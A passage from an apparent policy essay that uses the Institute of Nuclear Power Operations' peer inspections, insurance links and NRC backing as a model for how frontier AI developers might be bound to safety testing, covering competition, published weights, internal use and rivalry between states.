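The American nuclear industry is much smaller. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Officials quoted in Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* said that before then each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". The utilities learned from the accident that one badly run plant could ruin the whole industry, which is what the book's title refers to. By the end of the year they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

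Every company with a licence to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO, which now has 22 members. Its inspectors, who are either permanent staff or engineers on loan from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years. They judge the plant against standards that often go beyond what the law requires and grade it from 1 (best) to 5.

INPO shares the grades with the other utilities but not with the public. At a yearly conference, its president gathers the chief executives in a private room and reads out the grade for each site. The oil spill commission, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, reported that a chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. About 40% of sites got a 1, and none had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

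A bad grade also raises a utility's insurance premiums. The utilities insure their plants through a company they jointly own, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charges less for plants with good grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else. No utility has ever tried this, and if one did, the insurer's board would probably discuss withdrawing its cover.

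The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had no legal authority over the utilities, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991). Some members challenged it during its first five years, according to a presentation published by CSIS. Much of its reputation for toughness comes from what happened at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including workers asleep on the job, and the plant's managers didn't satisfy them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, then ordered the plant to shut. An industry panel convened by INPO condemned the utility's plan for reopening it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

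INPO could embarrass Peach Bottom's managers, but the NRC could close their plant. INPO still relies on the NRC's power. If a utility breaks a federal rule and doesn't report it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which includes INPO's own account, describes the two bodies' roles as complementary but separate.

American nuclear plants have become more reliable since 1979. Emergency shutdowns are much less frequent, and the typical plant can now produce more than 93% of its maximum output. Jeff Place of INPO gives the utilities' own staff most of the credit, in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). It is hard to say how much INPO added, because the NRC was also regulating the plants throughout, and owners had a commercial reason to improve, since a plant earns nothing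 while it is shut down.

Critics doubt that so close a group can be strict with itself. The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants too gently, and has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog Project on Government Oversight, reported that many observers thought the industry had captured the NRC. Secrecy may encourage plant staff to be frank with inspectors, but it makes these criticisms hard to test and keeps the public from learning which plants did badly.

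INPO's record fits Olson's argument, since two dozen utilities kept up a demanding private regime while a much larger number of power companies could not. But the nuclear utilities also had a regulator that could take away their licences, whereas before 2005 no official could fine a power company for breaking NERC's rules. Enforcement may explain the different results as much as the number of companies does.

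### What AI developers lack

James Ellis, a retired admiral who ran INPO until 2012, doubts that other industries can copy it. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015) lists several advantages the utilities had. They mostly served separate regions and competed little. They used almost identical technology and had few trade secrets. They had all lived through the same crisis.

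Frontier AI developers sell to the same customers everywhere, and their methods are among their most valuable secrets. A utility could let another utility's engineer inspect its reactor without revealing much of value. If Google sent an engineer to inspect OpenAI's training methods, OpenAI would risk losing its lead, and both companies would worry about antitrust law. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) expected to borrow about 650 people from the industry for short visits in 2025. An equivalent body for AI would have to hire neutral inspectors instead.

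Competition for customers also makes companies feel less like hostages to each other's accidents. Suppose two companies each have sales of $50 billion, and an accident at the first makes a fifth of each company's customers give up the product. If the companies are local monopolies, each is left with $40 billion, so the second has reason to care how careful the first is. If customers can switch, half of the first company's remaining customers may move to the second. The first is then left with $20 billion and the second with $60 billion, which is more than before the accident.

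An AI accident could still hurt every developer if it led to a ban or a general loss of trust. But a developer that expects to win its rival's customers has less reason to help the rival improve.

A law could make the developers depend on one another more. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident at one American reactor costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, every other operator must contribute. A similar pool for AI might require five developers to share the cost of any accident that the responsible company couldn't pay for. If the bill came to $10 billion, each would owe $2 billion, so each would want the others to test properly. The pool could refuse to cover a developer that skipped the official test, much as the nuclear insurer expects its members to belong to INPO.

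If AI developers ran such a pool, a government should decide who could join, because the members might refuse to insure a promising newcomer. Nuclear utilities have less reason to exclude newcomers. INPO admitted its first advanced reactor developer, TerraPower, in July 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

### Four conditions for a rule that holds

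A penalty deters a developer from skimping on testing only if the expected loss is more than the gain, so a binding regime is more likely to hold when four conditions are met.

Breaches should be observable, because otherwise the developer's expected loss from breaking the rule is too small to deter it. The authorities should control access to something the developer needs, such as a market, a licence or insurance, because a fine they can't collect won't deter it. The developer's gain from a breach should be something that money can offset, because otherwise no financial penalty will be large enough.

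The developers should also face similar costs, because one with much more to gain from skimping on tests can cause the others to skimp too. Suppose three developers would gain $50 million, $60 million and $400 million by skimping while the others comply. The regulator catches one breach in four and can impose a loss of $300 million, so the expected loss is $75 million, which deters the first two developers but not the third. Once the third skimps, the others lose customers to it while they wait to finish testing. If this doubles what they would gain by skimping, as in the earlier game, their gains become $100 million and $120 million, and they skimp too. A fine set as a percentage of revenue reduces this problem, because the developers with the most to gain are often the largest.

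| Condition | Electricity grid | Nuclear plants | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Observable breaches** | Audits, self-reports and blackouts | Regular inspections on site | Releases are visible, but testing and internal use mostly aren't |
| **Similar costs** | Vary with the size of the company | Fairly similar, with near-identical technology | Depend on a developer's size and place in the race |
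| **Control of access** | Companies need the shared grid | Plants need a licence and insurance | Strong over companies that sell at home, weak over others |
| **Gains that money can offset** | Mostly | Mostly | Doubtful if a developer or state expects a decisive lead |

Having few competitors helps mainly with the first of these, because a regulator can watch six companies closely. It may make the second harder, because one unusual developer makes up a large share of a small group. It does little for the other two.

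### Foreign developers and published models

A government can require a foreign developer to follow its testing rules before selling to its citizens, as the EU does. Whether this changes the developer's behaviour depends on how much it sells in that market. A company earning $200 million a year in the United States would leave the US market rather than take a test that cost it $300 million in lost sales elsewhere.

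The import rule would still help the regime at home, because American companies wouldn't have to compete with untested foreign models for American customers, although they still would abroad. Without the rule, American companies would face rivals in the United States that they knew would skimp on testing, and only the higher of the two penalties described earlier would keep the American companies from skimping too.

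NERC shows that one set of rules can apply in two countries when both need it. Canadian authorities aren't subject to FERC, but they have recognised NERC's role under their own arrangements because the Canadian and American grids are connected. An AI developer in China doesn't need access to the American market in the same way, particularly if it has enough customers and computing power at home.

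Officials can easily see when a developer publishes its model's weights for anyone to download, and they can fine a company with assets in the country for publishing without a test. But they can't recall the copies. Anyone with suitable computers can run the model, remove its safeguards or train it further, so a group of six developers can become a group of thousands. A published model should therefore have to pass the weapons tests without its safeguards. Officials could also forbid large cloud companies to host models that had never passed. This would make such models harder to use on a large scale, but it wouldn't stop a small group with its own machines.

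### Models kept for internal use

When a company never sells its best model, rivals and officials have little to observe. In the repeated game, only a very patient firm complies when its rival is so unlikely to notice a breach. Officials also can't impose the usual commercial penalty of delaying a launch. They can still reduce the company's revenue by suspending any older models it sells, but a company that has no products and relies on patient investors has no sales revenue to lose.

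INPO's methods suggest a partial answer. Besides visiting plants every two years, INPO collects operating data from them every month, and its staff look for early signs of decline. A law could similarly require developers to keep records of every large training run and internal deployment, and let inspectors compare those records with the computing power the company had bought. If a company had bought enough computing power for three large models but reported only two, inspectors could ask how it had used the rest. Employees who reported missing records would need protection from dismissal.

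Inspectors at AI developers would be looking for dangers that are harder to see than an engineer asleep in a control room. A developer can copy a model to another data centre in hours, while a reactor stays where it was built. INPO's inspectors also know roughly what a well-run plant looks like, but nobody has decades of experience of what safe internal use of AI models involves.

### Rivalry between states

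A government that thinks AI will decide its military position may not want its developers to comply. Suppose a company faces an expected penalty of $500 million for skipping a test that takes three months. If its government would pay $5 billion to get the model three months sooner, the government can reimburse the company for the penalty or tell the regulator not to impose one. The threat of lost exports would be too small for the same reason.

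A company can reach this position without a government's help. Its managers may believe that whoever builds the most powerful AI first will shape the future, and that a rival would use it badly. Armstrong and colleagues call this high enmity. Losing money would matter little to such managers if they expected to win, so a regulator would need the power to stop the release or the training run itself.

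Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging rival projects, and the nuclear industry has had some success with the first two. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, plant operators formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose teams inspect plants across borders. Its regional centre in Atlanta, which INPO runs, has American and Chinese members. But in recent years American export controls have limited what INPO can share abroad, even though the information is about the safety of power stations, which give neither country much advantage over the other.

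Governments would guard frontier AI far more closely. They might still accept a narrow exchange in which each let the other confirm that its developers had run agreed weapons tests on their models, without seeing the models or the scores. Each would comply only while it believed the other was complying, and neither could fine the other for a breach. The agreement would therefore depend on inspections that could reveal cheating before the cheater gained a significant lead.
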